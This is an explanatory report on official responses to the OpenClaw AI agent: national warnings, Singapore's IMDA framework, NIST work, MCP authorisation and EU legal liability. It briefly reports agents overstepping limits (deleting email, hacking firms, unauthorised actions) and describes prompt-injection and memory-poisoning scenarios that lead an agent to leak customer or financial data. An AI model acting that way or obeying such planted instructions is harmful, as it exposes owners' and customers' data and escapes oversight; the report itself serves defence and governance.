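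Its main advice on permissions was to grant "only the minimum access rights necessary" and to avoid giving an agent an administrator account. It told people not to hand over identity documents, bank account numbers or passwords without good reason. It suggested that a person keep final control over decisions that could seriously affect someone, such as sending data or changing system settings.

On the same day, AFP reported that the Hong Kong government had warned its departments not to install OpenClaw (*Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw*, The Star, 2026). An official referred to devices "linked with the government network" in comments that The Peninsula also carried. Unlike the notices in mainland China, this restriction is supported by a public official's comments.

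The Chinese University of Hong Kong went further on 27 March, telling users not to install OpenClaw or its variants on any machine connected to the campus network, and not to process personal data with any such tool (CUHK, 2026). Because the instruction includes variants, it also covers modified copies.

The PCPD published fuller guidance on 25 August, with nine recommendations and a checklist that covers the steps from choosing an agent to uninstalling it. The PCPD (2026) tells users to define high-risk actions in advance, withdraw rights for sensitive actions once they are no longer needed, and regularly review what the agent has stored in its long-term memory. It also tells them not to use one-click installation from unverified sources. The checklist draws on the TC260 guideline from July.

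Reed Smith, a law firm, describes Hong Kong's guidance as non-binding and based on principles, and the mainland's rules as more prescriptive. But the PCPD says that an agent is not a legal person and that the organisation using it must comply with the privacy ordinance. A company may break no rule by ignoring the checklist, though it is still liable under the ordinance if its agent leaks customer data.

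### Alerts in other countries

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommended OpenClaw only for IT professionals who know how to configure and secure servers. According to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines*, the BSI advised them to use a dedicated system or a sandbox, and warned that a wrong setting could quickly let someone take over the server. The agency was especially critical of shared skills, many of which contained malware.

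The BSI also publishes technical alerts. heise online's *Over 60 security vulnerabilities in AI assistant OpenClaw resolved* reports that the BSI's response team, CERT-Bund, listed 67 OpenClaw security problems. One notice from the BSI (2026) describes a flaw that could let a remote, anonymous attacker run programs on the owner's machine. Such notices help owners decide whether to update, but they contain little about whether the agent should have so much access. The BSI's advice to users addresses that question better.

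Singapore's advice is the most detailed about permissions. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, published on 28 May 2026, draws on a case study by another Singaporean agency. It advises individuals to run OpenClaw under an account with as few rights as possible and to keep passwords and financial records out of its reach. It advises organisations to use several agents with narrow tasks instead of one with broad access, give them short-lived credentials, and send their outgoing connections through a proxy that enforces rules.

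The Singaporean agency also wants software controls, "not just prompt-layer instructions", to require approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Summer Yue's agent lacked this protection. The agency says organisations should then test these controls by trying actions that the software ought to block. It also tells organisations to verify that NanoClaw or NemoClaw meets their needs.

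Thailand's national computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, described OpenClaw's risks to users on 25 February. Three weeks later it warned that an agent could be tricked into putting private data in a web link. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* notes that some chat apps fetch link previews automatically, so the data may leak even if the owner never clicks the link.

In the United Kingdom, public warnings cover AI agents in general. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) co-wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which tells organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access". An NCSC blog post reprinted by New Business advises organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks.

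The NCSC published further interim advice on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. It called for sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The British privacy regulator had said in January that organisations using agents remain fully responsible for complying with data protection law.

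In South Korea, the documented restrictions came from private companies. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reports that Kakao barred OpenClaw from its internal network and work devices in early February "to protect the company's information assets", and that Naver and Danggeun also restricted it. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026) also mentions government warnings, but it does not name the authority behind them and so does not establish that a Korean authority issued an alert.

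### How the responses compare

| Place | Furthest step known | Position on permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Restrictions on state bodies, reported from unnamed sources | Minimum rights, no administrator account, human approval for important actions |
| Hong Kong | Restriction on government departments | Minimum rights, no administrator account, human control of important decisions |
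| Germany | Technical alerts and advice | A dedicated system or a sandbox, set up by IT professionals |
| Netherlands | Advice | No use on systems with sensitive or confidential data |
| Singapore | Advice | An account with few rights, narrow agents, approvals enforced by software |
| United Kingdom | Advice on agents in general | No broad or unrestricted access |

The authorities agree to a surprising degree, given their different legal systems. Most recommend least privilege in some form, but that advice is hard to follow while an OpenClaw agent has unrestricted use of the command line. Running the agent without an administrator account protects the operating system and other people's accounts, but not the owner's own documents or email, which the owner usually cares about most.

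Advice to keep the agent and the data apart is more useful to an ordinary person, because someone can follow the Dutch warning without understanding sandboxes or allowlists. But it also rules out many of the tasks that make an agent attractive, including the invoice assistant's. The German advice avoids this problem by leaving the software to experts, though OpenClaw's developers have since made it easier for everyone else to install.

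Nearly all the advice also relies on users and their organisations to act. China's March guidelines are the main exception, since they include cloud providers and developers. The authorities could reach far more people by persuading the OpenClaw Foundation to turn the sandbox on by default. A public warning may add some pressure on the project, but the sandbox was still off by default in the autumn.

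### Fines and investigations

No enforcement over OpenClaw is known, but authorities may have looked into cases, since regulators often keep early inquiries confidential. The Chinese notices to banks and agencies restricted the state's own organisations and did not punish anyone for past use.

The most closely related enforcement steps concern AI companies' own agents. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records about AI safety incidents, and OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

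The EU may go further and open formal investigations in December over agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms. Early that month, it was assessing replies from the same two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

US and European regulators were also questioning banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and their plans for recovering from cyberattacks, according to *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based on six sources. The questioning is ordinary supervision so far, but a bank supervisor can demand changes without first proving that an agent has caused harm.

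OpenAI and Anthropic are easier targets for a regulator than an open-source project. Each company runs its own models, keeps records of what they did and has revenue to pay a fine. The OpenClaw Foundation does not run its users' agents, so the first penalty involving OpenClaw may fall on an organisation that used it carelessly with other people's data. The Dutch and Hong Kong privacy authorities could pursue such a case under laws they already enforce.

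## Official guidance and technical standards

Warnings mostly cover where not to use an agent, but an organisation that uses one anyway needs to know which limits are adequate and how to show that they work. Singapore has published the most detailed guidance on this, in a framework for AI agents generally and a case study on OpenClaw. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked companies and researchers for evidence in early 2026. None of this guidance is binding by itself.

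### Singapore's framework

Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which digital minister Josephine Teo launched in Davos on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. IMDA released version 1.5 of the framework (IMDA, 2026) on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies, and updated it again on 5 June.

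IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (the systems it can reach and what it can do there) from its autonomy (how freely it decides what steps to take). An invoice assistant with read-only access has a small action-space even if it plans all its own work. Permissions limit the action-space, while autonomy depends mainly on the agent's instructions and how often a person steps in.

IMDA prefers limits that software enforces by fixed rules. If an agent should not use a tool, IMDA advises the organisation to block the tool or make it read-only, instead of telling the model not to use it. For risks too varied for fixed rules, such as harmful content, IMDA allows a model to do the checks. Where a limit is less reliable, it wants more monitoring or human review.

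The limits should be stricter when an error could do more harm or is more likely. Sensitive data and irreversible actions increase the harm. Complex tasks and exposure to outside content make errors more likely. IMDA counts an action as hard to reverse if it creates further obligations, for example by entering into a contract. On that test, the invoice agent in OpenAI's example should have asked before renewing the subscription, even though the price was within its limit.

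The framework includes an example from Dayos, a Singaporean automation company that sorts its internal IT requests by risk:

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets and access requests | Complete them with the user's confirmation, subject to regular audits of a sample |
| 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
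| 10% | Security changes and changes to permissions | Nothing |

The approach is sensible, but the first row shows how hard it is to judge reversibility. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but if an impostor obtains one, the company cannot recover any data the impostor has already copied by changing the password again.

### An identity for each agent

In January, IMDA recommended that every agent have a unique identity, which "may need to be tied" to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Under version 1.5, which is firmer, other systems should be able to verify the identity cryptographically, and somebody must be accountable for it. IMDA also wants organisations to issue all agent identities from one central system, so they can find and remove agents they no longer need. Records should show whether an agent acted independently or for a particular person.

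An agent's permissions should be limited in scope, expire after a set time or session, and not be transferable to another agent. People should generally not be allowed to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Under this rule, if a trainee asked a shared agent about payroll, the agent would use the trainee's rights for that request, and the file server would deny access to the payroll folder.

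Everyone who can message an OpenClaw agent shares its access to tools. IMDA's case study *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) says the software does not natively support detailed permissions for each user. The case study suggests restricting who can post in the channel, or requiring a person's approval for certain actions. Both measures reduce the danger, but neither gives a trainee and an accountant different rights.

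IMDA admits that identity systems generally are not ready for agents. Most grant fixed permissions and assume a single user. They have trouble with agents that serve several people or start other agents to do part of their work. The OpenClaw audit found that restrictions could disappear when one agent handed work to another in this way.

### What the OpenClaw case study asks for

IMDA published the case study on 14 May, drawing on the experience of two other Singaporean agencies and of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. It advises organisations not to use OpenClaw in its open-source form for critical systems, and individuals to avoid using it for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. For other uses, the case study recommends several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent. One agent might manage a calendar while another works on code.

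Narrow roles help only if the agents are also separate from each other. Two OpenClaw agents that run without a sandbox under the same user account can read the same files, whatever their roles. IMDA therefore also recommends a dedicated device or a separate cloud server. It warns that containers and virtual machines may not be enough on their own because they share the host's kernel. This is true of containers, but virtual machines run their own kernels.

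Each agent should have accounts and credentials used only for its work. IMDA prefers that a proxy add the real credentials to the agent's requests, so that the agent never holds them. Owners should replace credentials regularly, and immediately if the agent behaves oddly, a skill turns out to be malicious or someone discloses a vulnerability. Taken literally, the last condition is impractical, because researchers reported OpenClaw flaws so often in the spring that an owner would have been replacing credentials daily. It makes more sense to replace them after a disclosure only if the flaw affects the owner's version and could have exposed them.

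IMDA also warns that harmless-looking notes in an agent's memory can combine into a harmful instruction. For example, an agent might have one note to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report, and another to copy any combined data to an outside backup. Following both, it would send the company's financial data to an outsider. Someone reviewing each note separately would probably miss this, but blocking unapproved destinations would stop the transfer.

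### Approvals and controls outside the agent's reach

The case study recommends human approval before an agent makes payments, changes live systems, deletes critical data or sends messages on an organisation's behalf. Software should enforce the approval where possible, because a model can forget or bypass an instruction to ask. IMDA suggests testing this by telling the agent to "clean up the folder". The agent should pause, show what it intends to delete and wait. The tester should also refuse approval to see what the agent does, and repeat the test within a long task. Testing within a long task might have exposed the weakness in Summer Yue's instruction.

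In the wider framework, IMDA adds that approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. If the approval system fails or nobody is available, the software should refuse the action. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written reason for each approval or rejection, which at least makes it harder to respond without reading the request.

Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without requiring approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a terminal command can be permanent for a project or a particular command. If a permitted command later looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can require approval again. This is safer than relying completely on the stored approval, but the software still has to detect danger from a command's text, which OpenClaw's command check has repeatedly failed to do.

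Other controls should run in separate software that the agent can neither open nor change. In the case study, IMDA names the kill switch (which stops the agent at once), the rules on outgoing connections, and logging. An ordinary OpenClaw installation lacks this separation, but an owner can get closer to it by running the agent under a limited account and keeping the proxy and logs on another machine.

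The case study adds that OpenClaw by default stores its logs in a temporary folder, which the computer clears when it restarts. Owners should save the logs in a permanent location that the agent cannot edit, since a manipulated agent could otherwise remove the evidence.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, takes separation much further with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. A protected area of the computer's hardware checks every action against these limits. It also holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent sees only reference numbers and the reasons for any warnings. Terminal 3 says this design eliminates the risk of the agent leaking the data. The design does remove the most direct route for a leak, but the hardware would also enforce any limit the director set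 by mistake.

### Testing forbidden actions

IMDA asks organisations to try actions that their controls should block. These tests can reveal a setting that has no effect because another part of the system overrides it. One of the network blocks that Mark Bartlett tested failed without warning. IMDA also wants organisations to decide what counts as a pass before testing, so that they cannot explain away a bad result afterwards.

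The framework describes one such test, of an internal agent that answered questions about the business of City Developments Limited, a Singaporean property company. The consultancy Knovel Engineering used seven accounts and four subject areas, including property and finance, to test whether employees could get information from the agent that they had no right to see. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and approached forbidden subjects gradually over several questions. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts, a comparison that could reveal a leak even if the agent had formally refused.

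In another test, Google and several Singaporean agencies checked whether an agent helping people apply for social assistance left out personal details that the application did not need. In a significant number of cases, the agent included them. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed that it had to use everything it knew. Access rules would not catch this mistake, because the agent was allowed to read the information and fill in the form, so only an examination of the finished application would reveal it.

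Singapore's guidance may carry more weight than its voluntary status suggests. MLex's *Singapore uses OpenClaw case study to signal AI governance risks* (2026) interprets the case study as a sign of what regulators will expect. A company that had an accident while using OpenClaw would find it awkward to explain why it had ignored official advice about that program.

### NIST's work on agents

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* on 8 January 2026 and accepted responses until 9 March. CAISI asked how to limit an agent's access to its environment, when people should approve its actions, and whether software can undo unwanted ones. It also asked how to assess the security of a particular agent, and whether the available documentation differs between open-source and closed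 systems.

The request focuses on risks that come from the language model, such as prompt injection, hidden backdoors and models that pursue the wrong objective. It excludes ordinary software faults, including weak authentication. That scope is reasonable for research into new problems, but it leaves out much of what has gone wrong with OpenClaw's gateway and messaging channels.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents create new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. Respondents also agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

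The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most common requests in the filings, including separate identities with limited credentials, least privilege, human oversight that increases with risk, and monitoring that allows actions to be reversed. Respondents also asked for a layer of fixed rules outside the model, which is close to what IMDA recommends, and for an "overlay" that would adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to agents. Because the respondents chose to take part, the filings show what they want but don't prove that these measures work.

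A separate NIST centre has proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The centre released the initial public draft on 5 February, and comments closed on 2 April. According to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards*, the draft covers how to identify an agent, authorise its actions, delegate a person's access to it and keep records that nobody can later deny. The centre also asks about controls against prompt injection.

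The draft sets no requirements for permission systems. NIST planned to use the comments to decide what the project should cover and whether to build a demonstration. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session notice, says that the paper received more than 600 formal responses and that the demonstration project is planned.

On 17 February, CAISI brought this work together in the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out plans to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. The resulting guidelines are to be voluntary. The law firm Pillsbury sees NIST's recent steps as a sign that the federal government is paying more attention to identity management and security controls for agents.

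According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the institute develops security evaluations partly so that consumers can compare products. These evaluations would be especially useful to people choosing an open-source agent. Someone choosing between OpenClaw and IronClaw now has to rely on research such as the 16 attacks by Pirch and colleagues, which may describe versions that are months old.

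### The joint guidance and OWASP's list

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian and British cybersecurity agencies, rules out the kind of broad access that an OpenClaw agent has by default. An organisation that wants to follow the guidance therefore has to change the agent's settings before first using it.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free security advice for software developers, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025. It lists risks instead of required controls:

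- hijacking of an agent's goals
- misuse of tools
- abuse of identity and privileges
- weaknesses in the supply chain
- unexpected code execution
- poisoning of memory and context
- insecure communication between agents
- failures that spread from one agent to others
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents.

OpenClaw's history already includes examples of several items on the list. Malicious skills on ClawHub are a supply-chain problem, and the attacks that Ma and colleagues tested were memory poisoning. Developers can use the list to find gaps in their tests, such as having 50 tests for unexpected code execution and none for memory poisoning. But a test for every item would not show that an agent is safe, because each item covers many different attacks.

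### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

MCP, the common standard for connecting agents to tools, has its own rules on authorisation. They build on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. Suppose the invoice assistant connects to an accounting service through an MCP server. Under the protocol version dated 25 November 2025, the connection works roughly as follows:

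1. The agent's software contacts the MCP server, which refuses the request and says where to get authorisation.
2. The user logs in on a web page and sees which rights, called scopes, the software is asking for.
3. If the user agrees, the software receives a token made for that MCP server.
4. The server checks that the token is valid, was meant for it and covers the requested action.

The server must not pass this token to another service. To contact one, it must obtain a separate token. This rule addresses the confused-deputy problem, because otherwise a server could use access that the user had granted for another purpose.

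These rules have large gaps for a personal agent. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and the OAuth rules apply to servers the agent reaches over HTTP, the protocol used for websites. A server that runs as a local program on the owner's computer normally takes its credentials from the environment it runs in. The service's designer also decides what each scope covers. If a single scope covers all payments, a valid token with that scope allows the agent to pay any amount.

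IMDA advises organisations to connect agents only to MCP servers on an allowlist and to run any code in a sandbox. It also suggests using MCP to filter sensitive data and record what agents do. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, was more cautious when it introduced programming agents to its own staff. It allowed no MCP servers in the first phase, then gradually began adding approved ones.

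### How the documents compare

| Document and issuer | Status | Identity | Least privilege | Approval | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for agents, IMDA | Version 1.5, voluntary | Unique, verifiable and tied to someone accountable | Minimum tools and data, for a limited time | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions | Records of failures that nobody can delete |
| OpenClaw case study, IMDA | Published 14 May 2026, voluntary | Dedicated accounts and credentials | Several narrow agents without administrator rights | Enforced by software where possible | Every action recorded and traceable |
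| Request for information, NIST | Closed 9 March 2026, no requirements | Asks about agents' dealings with login systems | Asks how to limit access | Asks about approval of consequential actions | Asks how to monitor agents |
| Identity concept paper, Booth and colleagues | Initial public draft, no requirements | Asks how to identify agents | Asks how to authorise them | Asks how people delegate access | Asks about auditing |
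| Agentic top 10, OWASP | Published 9 December 2025, voluntary | Lists abuse of identity as a risk | Lists abuse of privileges as a risk | Lists exploitation of human trust as a risk | Not a separate item |
| MCP authorisation rules, MCP project | Version of 25 November 2025, optional | Tokens for a particular server | Scopes | Consent when granting access | Left to developers |

The documents complement each other fairly well. IMDA describes the result an organisation should aim for, NIST is looking for ways to achieve and assess it, and MCP provides some of the technical mechanisms. They agree most clearly on limiting access and on knowing which agent did what. They are less consistent on approval. Under MCP, users give consent when they connect a service, which may not cover what the agent later decides to do, whereas IMDA wants a person to approve each important action.

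### What nobody can yet measure well

If an agent has no permission to write to a folder, the operating system will refuse every attempt, so one well-designed test can show that the rule works in that installation. Controls that depend on a model need many tests, because the same request can lead to different actions. IMDA therefore recommends repeating tests and varying the data.

Even if an agent resists 100 independent attacks of the same kind in testing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would have about a 78% chance of falling for at least one of 50 such attacks. Real attackers also change their methods when one fails, so the risk may be higher.

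Least privilege is difficult to measure because a system such as Noyan's can both withhold permissions that a task needs and grant permissions that it does not need. A developer can reduce either error rate by increasing the other. None of the documents in the table sets an acceptable level for either, and the right level would probably differ between access to a calendar and access to a bank account.

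Human oversight is even harder to measure. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that people approve everything without reading it, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. It would be better to plant requests that a careful person should refuse and count how many are approved. Yan's experiment did this with simulated assistants, and an organisation could do it with harmless test requests, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails.

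### How a volunteer project could show compliance

IMDA wrote its framework for organisations that deploy agents, so the OpenClaw Foundation cannot comply with it on behalf of its users. It could, however, show that its software supports the recommended controls. It could list each recommendation beside the setting that meets it, the default value and a test that anyone can run. For the invoice assistant, such tests might include the following:

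| Control | Forbidden action to try | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only credentials | Make a small payment in a test account | The payment service refuses |
| File limits | Open a harmless file outside the permitted folder | The sandbox refuses |
| Approval | Send a message to an outsider while nobody is available to approve it | The request expires and nothing leaves |
| Outgoing connections | Contact an address that is not on the allowlist | The proxy blocks and records the attempt |
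| Separate controls | Change the proxy's rules or delete its log | The agent has no access to either |

The tests should call the tools directly as well as through the model. If a tester only asks the agent to open a forbidden file, the model may decline, and the test would pass even if the sandbox were broken.

OpenClaw's developers already use automated tests, including one for the Telegram username flaw. The project releases new versions so often that a certificate for one version would be out of date within days, so automation is essential. Tests of fixed rules cost little and could run before every release. Tests that involve a model are slower and more expensive, so the project might run them only for major versions, perhaps with a sponsor's help.

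Published results would need to state the software version, the settings and, where relevant, the language model. Because the code is open, outsiders could repeat the tests and challenge the results, which is harder with a commercial agent that runs on a company's servers. Occasional independent audits could look for problems that the project's own tests miss.

With its current defaults, OpenClaw would fail the tests for file limits and approval. The developers could offer a restricted configuration that passes, provided they made clear that the results apply only to that configuration. Owners could run the same tests on their own machines after changing a setting, and the tests would fit naturally into OpenClaw's built-in security audit.

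## Which laws apply, and who is responsible for free software

The EU has no separate law for AI agents, but its existing laws cover much of the question of who is responsible when an agent causes damage. According to the law firm Steptoe, EU law does not define an AI agent, so several general laws apply at once. The most important are the AI Act, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices.

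In a hypothetical case, a small firm in the Netherlands installs OpenClaw on its own server, keeps the default settings and connects the agent to its customer mailbox. A stranger sends an email containing a hidden instruction, and the agent forwards 2,000 customer messages to an outside address.

Several parties had some influence on what the agent did, and the law treats each of them differently. Volunteers wrote part of the code, the OpenClaw Foundation published it and chose the default settings, and another company supplied the language model. The firm connected the mailbox and left the agent free to send mail. Different rules again would apply to a company paid to host the agent, or to a private person who set up the same agent at home.

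### The firm's duties under the GDPR

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use personal data, which here is the firm. Article 32 requires the firm to take security measures appropriate to the risk and to test them regularly. The article mentions encryption but not agents or sandboxes, so a regulator or court would have to decide whether the firm's settings were appropriate.

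The firm would have a weak defence. Its agent read mail from strangers, had access to customers' private messages and could send mail without approval, which is the combination Willison warned about in 2025. The firm's duty depends on the risk to its customers, not on whether the software was free.

The leak is a personal data breach even if nobody hacked the server, because the GDPR's definition covers unauthorised disclosure. The definition also covers accidental loss, so it could be a breach if an agent deleted a firm's customer email by mistake, as Summer Yue's agent did with her own email.

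Article 33 requires the firm to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours. The notice must describe what happened, roughly how many people it affects and what the firm is doing about it. Article 34 requires the firm to tell its customers as well if the risk to them is high.

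With OpenClaw's default log settings, a company that restarts the server may erase its best record of which messages the agent sent. Steptoe points out that an agent's persistent memory also makes it harder to honor people's rights to see and erase their data, because the company must first find everything the agent has saved about them.

An authority can fine the firm for security or notification failures, up to €10 million or 2% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Customers can also claim compensation under Article 82.

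If another company hosts the agent for the firm, the firm remains the controller and the host would normally be a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. The host has its own security duty and must tell the firm about a breach without undue delay.

The supplier of the language model is often a processor too, in which case the firm needs a contract with it that meets the GDPR's requirements. A consumer subscription to ChatGPT or Claude may not include one.

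The OpenClaw Foundation and its volunteers never receive the firm's mail, so they are neither controllers nor processors of it. Article 25 of the GDPR requires the firm to ensure data protection "by default", even though the firm did not write the software's defaults. The GDPR's introductory text only encourages software producers to consider data protection.

### Private users

The GDPR does not apply to a person's purely personal or household activities. Someone whose agent sorts family email has no duties under it, even though the mailbox contains other people's information. The exemption depends on the purpose, so a freelance accountant who uses the same agent for clients' mail is a controller.

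A private person can also lose the exemption by publishing information. In the Lindqvist case of 2003, the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover a woman who had put details about her colleagues on a public website. By the same reasoning, an owner whose agent describes a friend's illness in a public post may have to comply with the GDPR. The court did not have to consider what happens when software publishes the details on its own and the owner learns of it later.

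### How the AI Act applies to agents

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. The European Commission has confirmed that its existing definitions cover agents, according to Steptoe, but the Dutch data protection authority has called for clarification.

The Dutch government set out its view in Zwinkels and Aerdts (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken*, which contains a member of parliament's questions and State Secretary Aerdts's answers of 29 April. Aerdts described three ways in which the AI Act reaches agents:

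- **High-risk uses.** An agent that assesses pupils or serves as a medical device must meet strict requirements. People must be able to monitor it and stop it.
- **Contact with people.** If an agent can send emails or post online by itself, its provider must make clear that people are dealing with an AI system.
- **The underlying model.** Companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Aerdts noted that far-reaching autonomy and the ability to interact with other software could create such risks.

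Aerdts added that the Digital Services Act may require very large online platforms to deal with agents that run fake accounts or spread illegal content.

Zwinkels asked whether the existing rules were sufficient. Aerdts listed the rules but did not answer directly, and acknowledged elsewhere that it may become unclear who is responsible for an agent's actions. Aerdts was more definite about OpenClaw, repeating the data protection authority's advice to keep it away from private or confidential data. The answer is a useful guide to the law, but it does not identify who the provider is when thousands of people have written a free agent and a firm has configured it.

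In the example, the AI Act would add little to the GDPR. Answering customer enquiries is not normally a high-risk use, and the transparency duty would not have kept the mail private. But if the firm asked the same agent to rank job applicants, that use would fall within one of the high-risk areas. Under Article 25, someone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A firm could therefore take on these duties by giving an agent a new instruction, without changing any code.

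### The exemption for free software

The AI Act currently exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone supplies them or puts them into service for high-risk uses, or they fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited".

The exception for transparency matters most to OpenClaw, because the software can write to people in its owner's name. But transparency duties fall mainly on the provider, and it is not obvious who OpenClaw's provider is. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as one who develops a system, or has someone develop it, and either places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name.

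The OpenClaw Foundation can argue that it does not place anything on the market, because the Act's definition requires a commercial activity and the foundation gives the software away. A regulator could reply that the foundation puts the system into service by supplying it directly to users, which the Act covers even when the software is free. The foundation might answer that it supplies only a framework, which cannot act until the owner adds a language model. A firm that presents the finished agent to customers under its own name could also be the provider.

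The firm is best placed to carry out this duty because it knows that the agent will write to customers and can add a sentence to each message. The foundation cannot tell which copies write to strangers. But the text does not clearly assign the duty to the firm, so the Dutch authority had good reason to ask for clarification.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists other exemptions for free components and models. Suppliers of free components do not need a written agreement with each company that builds them into a high-risk system. Providers of open models have fewer documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

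The French consultancy inno3 considers the exemption for free AI "largely formal", because duties on copyright and training data still apply. This criticism is reasonable for organisations that train models, but it barely applies to OpenClaw, whose developers write software that uses other companies' models.

Private users are on firmer ground. The AI Act imposes no deployer's duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

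### The dates after the July 2026 changes

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules on high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, which has applied since 2 August. The law firm Abreu Advogados gives that date for the transparency rules generally. The table also includes the main dates from the Cyber Resilience Act.

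| Date | What applies | Main effect on agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act transparency duties | People must know when they are dealing with an agent |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act reporting duties | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act marking duty for older systems | Providers must mark AI-generated content, even from systems already on the market before August |
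| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for listed high-risk uses | Strict requirements for agents used in areas such as recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act | Security requirements for manufacturers and lighter duties for open-source stewards |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Strict requirements for agents in products such as medical devices |

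The July changes also added the term "Agentic AI" to the AI Act. The term appears in a list of codes used to specify which types of high-risk system testing bodies may assess. Its inclusion does not define agents or create duties for their developers.

### Commercial products and open-source stewards

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest to regulating the flaws in OpenClaw itself. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks of their products, fix vulnerabilities and supply security updates. Annex I also requires products to have a "secure by default configuration", protect against unauthorised access and protect stored data, for example by encrypting it, where the risk assessment shows these measures are relevant.

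A company selling OpenClaw with its current settings would have trouble meeting these requirements because the sandbox is off, commands run without approval, and stored secrets are unencrypted. The company could argue that an agent needs broad access to be useful, but it would have to justify that access in a documented risk assessment.

These duties apply only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A free product can still be commercial. Signs include charging more for support than it costs to provide, using the software as a platform to sell other services, and accepting donations that exceed costs with the aim of making a profit. Outside funding or regular releases do not by themselves make a project commercial. A non-profit organisation's development work is not commercial if the organisation uses all its earnings, after costs, for non-profit purposes.

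The volunteers who contributed to OpenClaw 2.0 therefore have no duties under the Act for that code, because they are not responsible for the project. The OpenClaw Foundation is probably an open-source software steward, which is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. The foundation seems to fit this definition because companies already build products on OpenClaw, but no authority is known to have classified it. A private individual cannot be a steward, so Steinberger would not have been one before the foundation existed.

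Under Article 24, stewards have much lighter duties than manufacturers. A steward must write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must also cooperate with authorities and show them the policy on request. It has some reporting duties too, but authorities cannot fine it for any breach of the Act.

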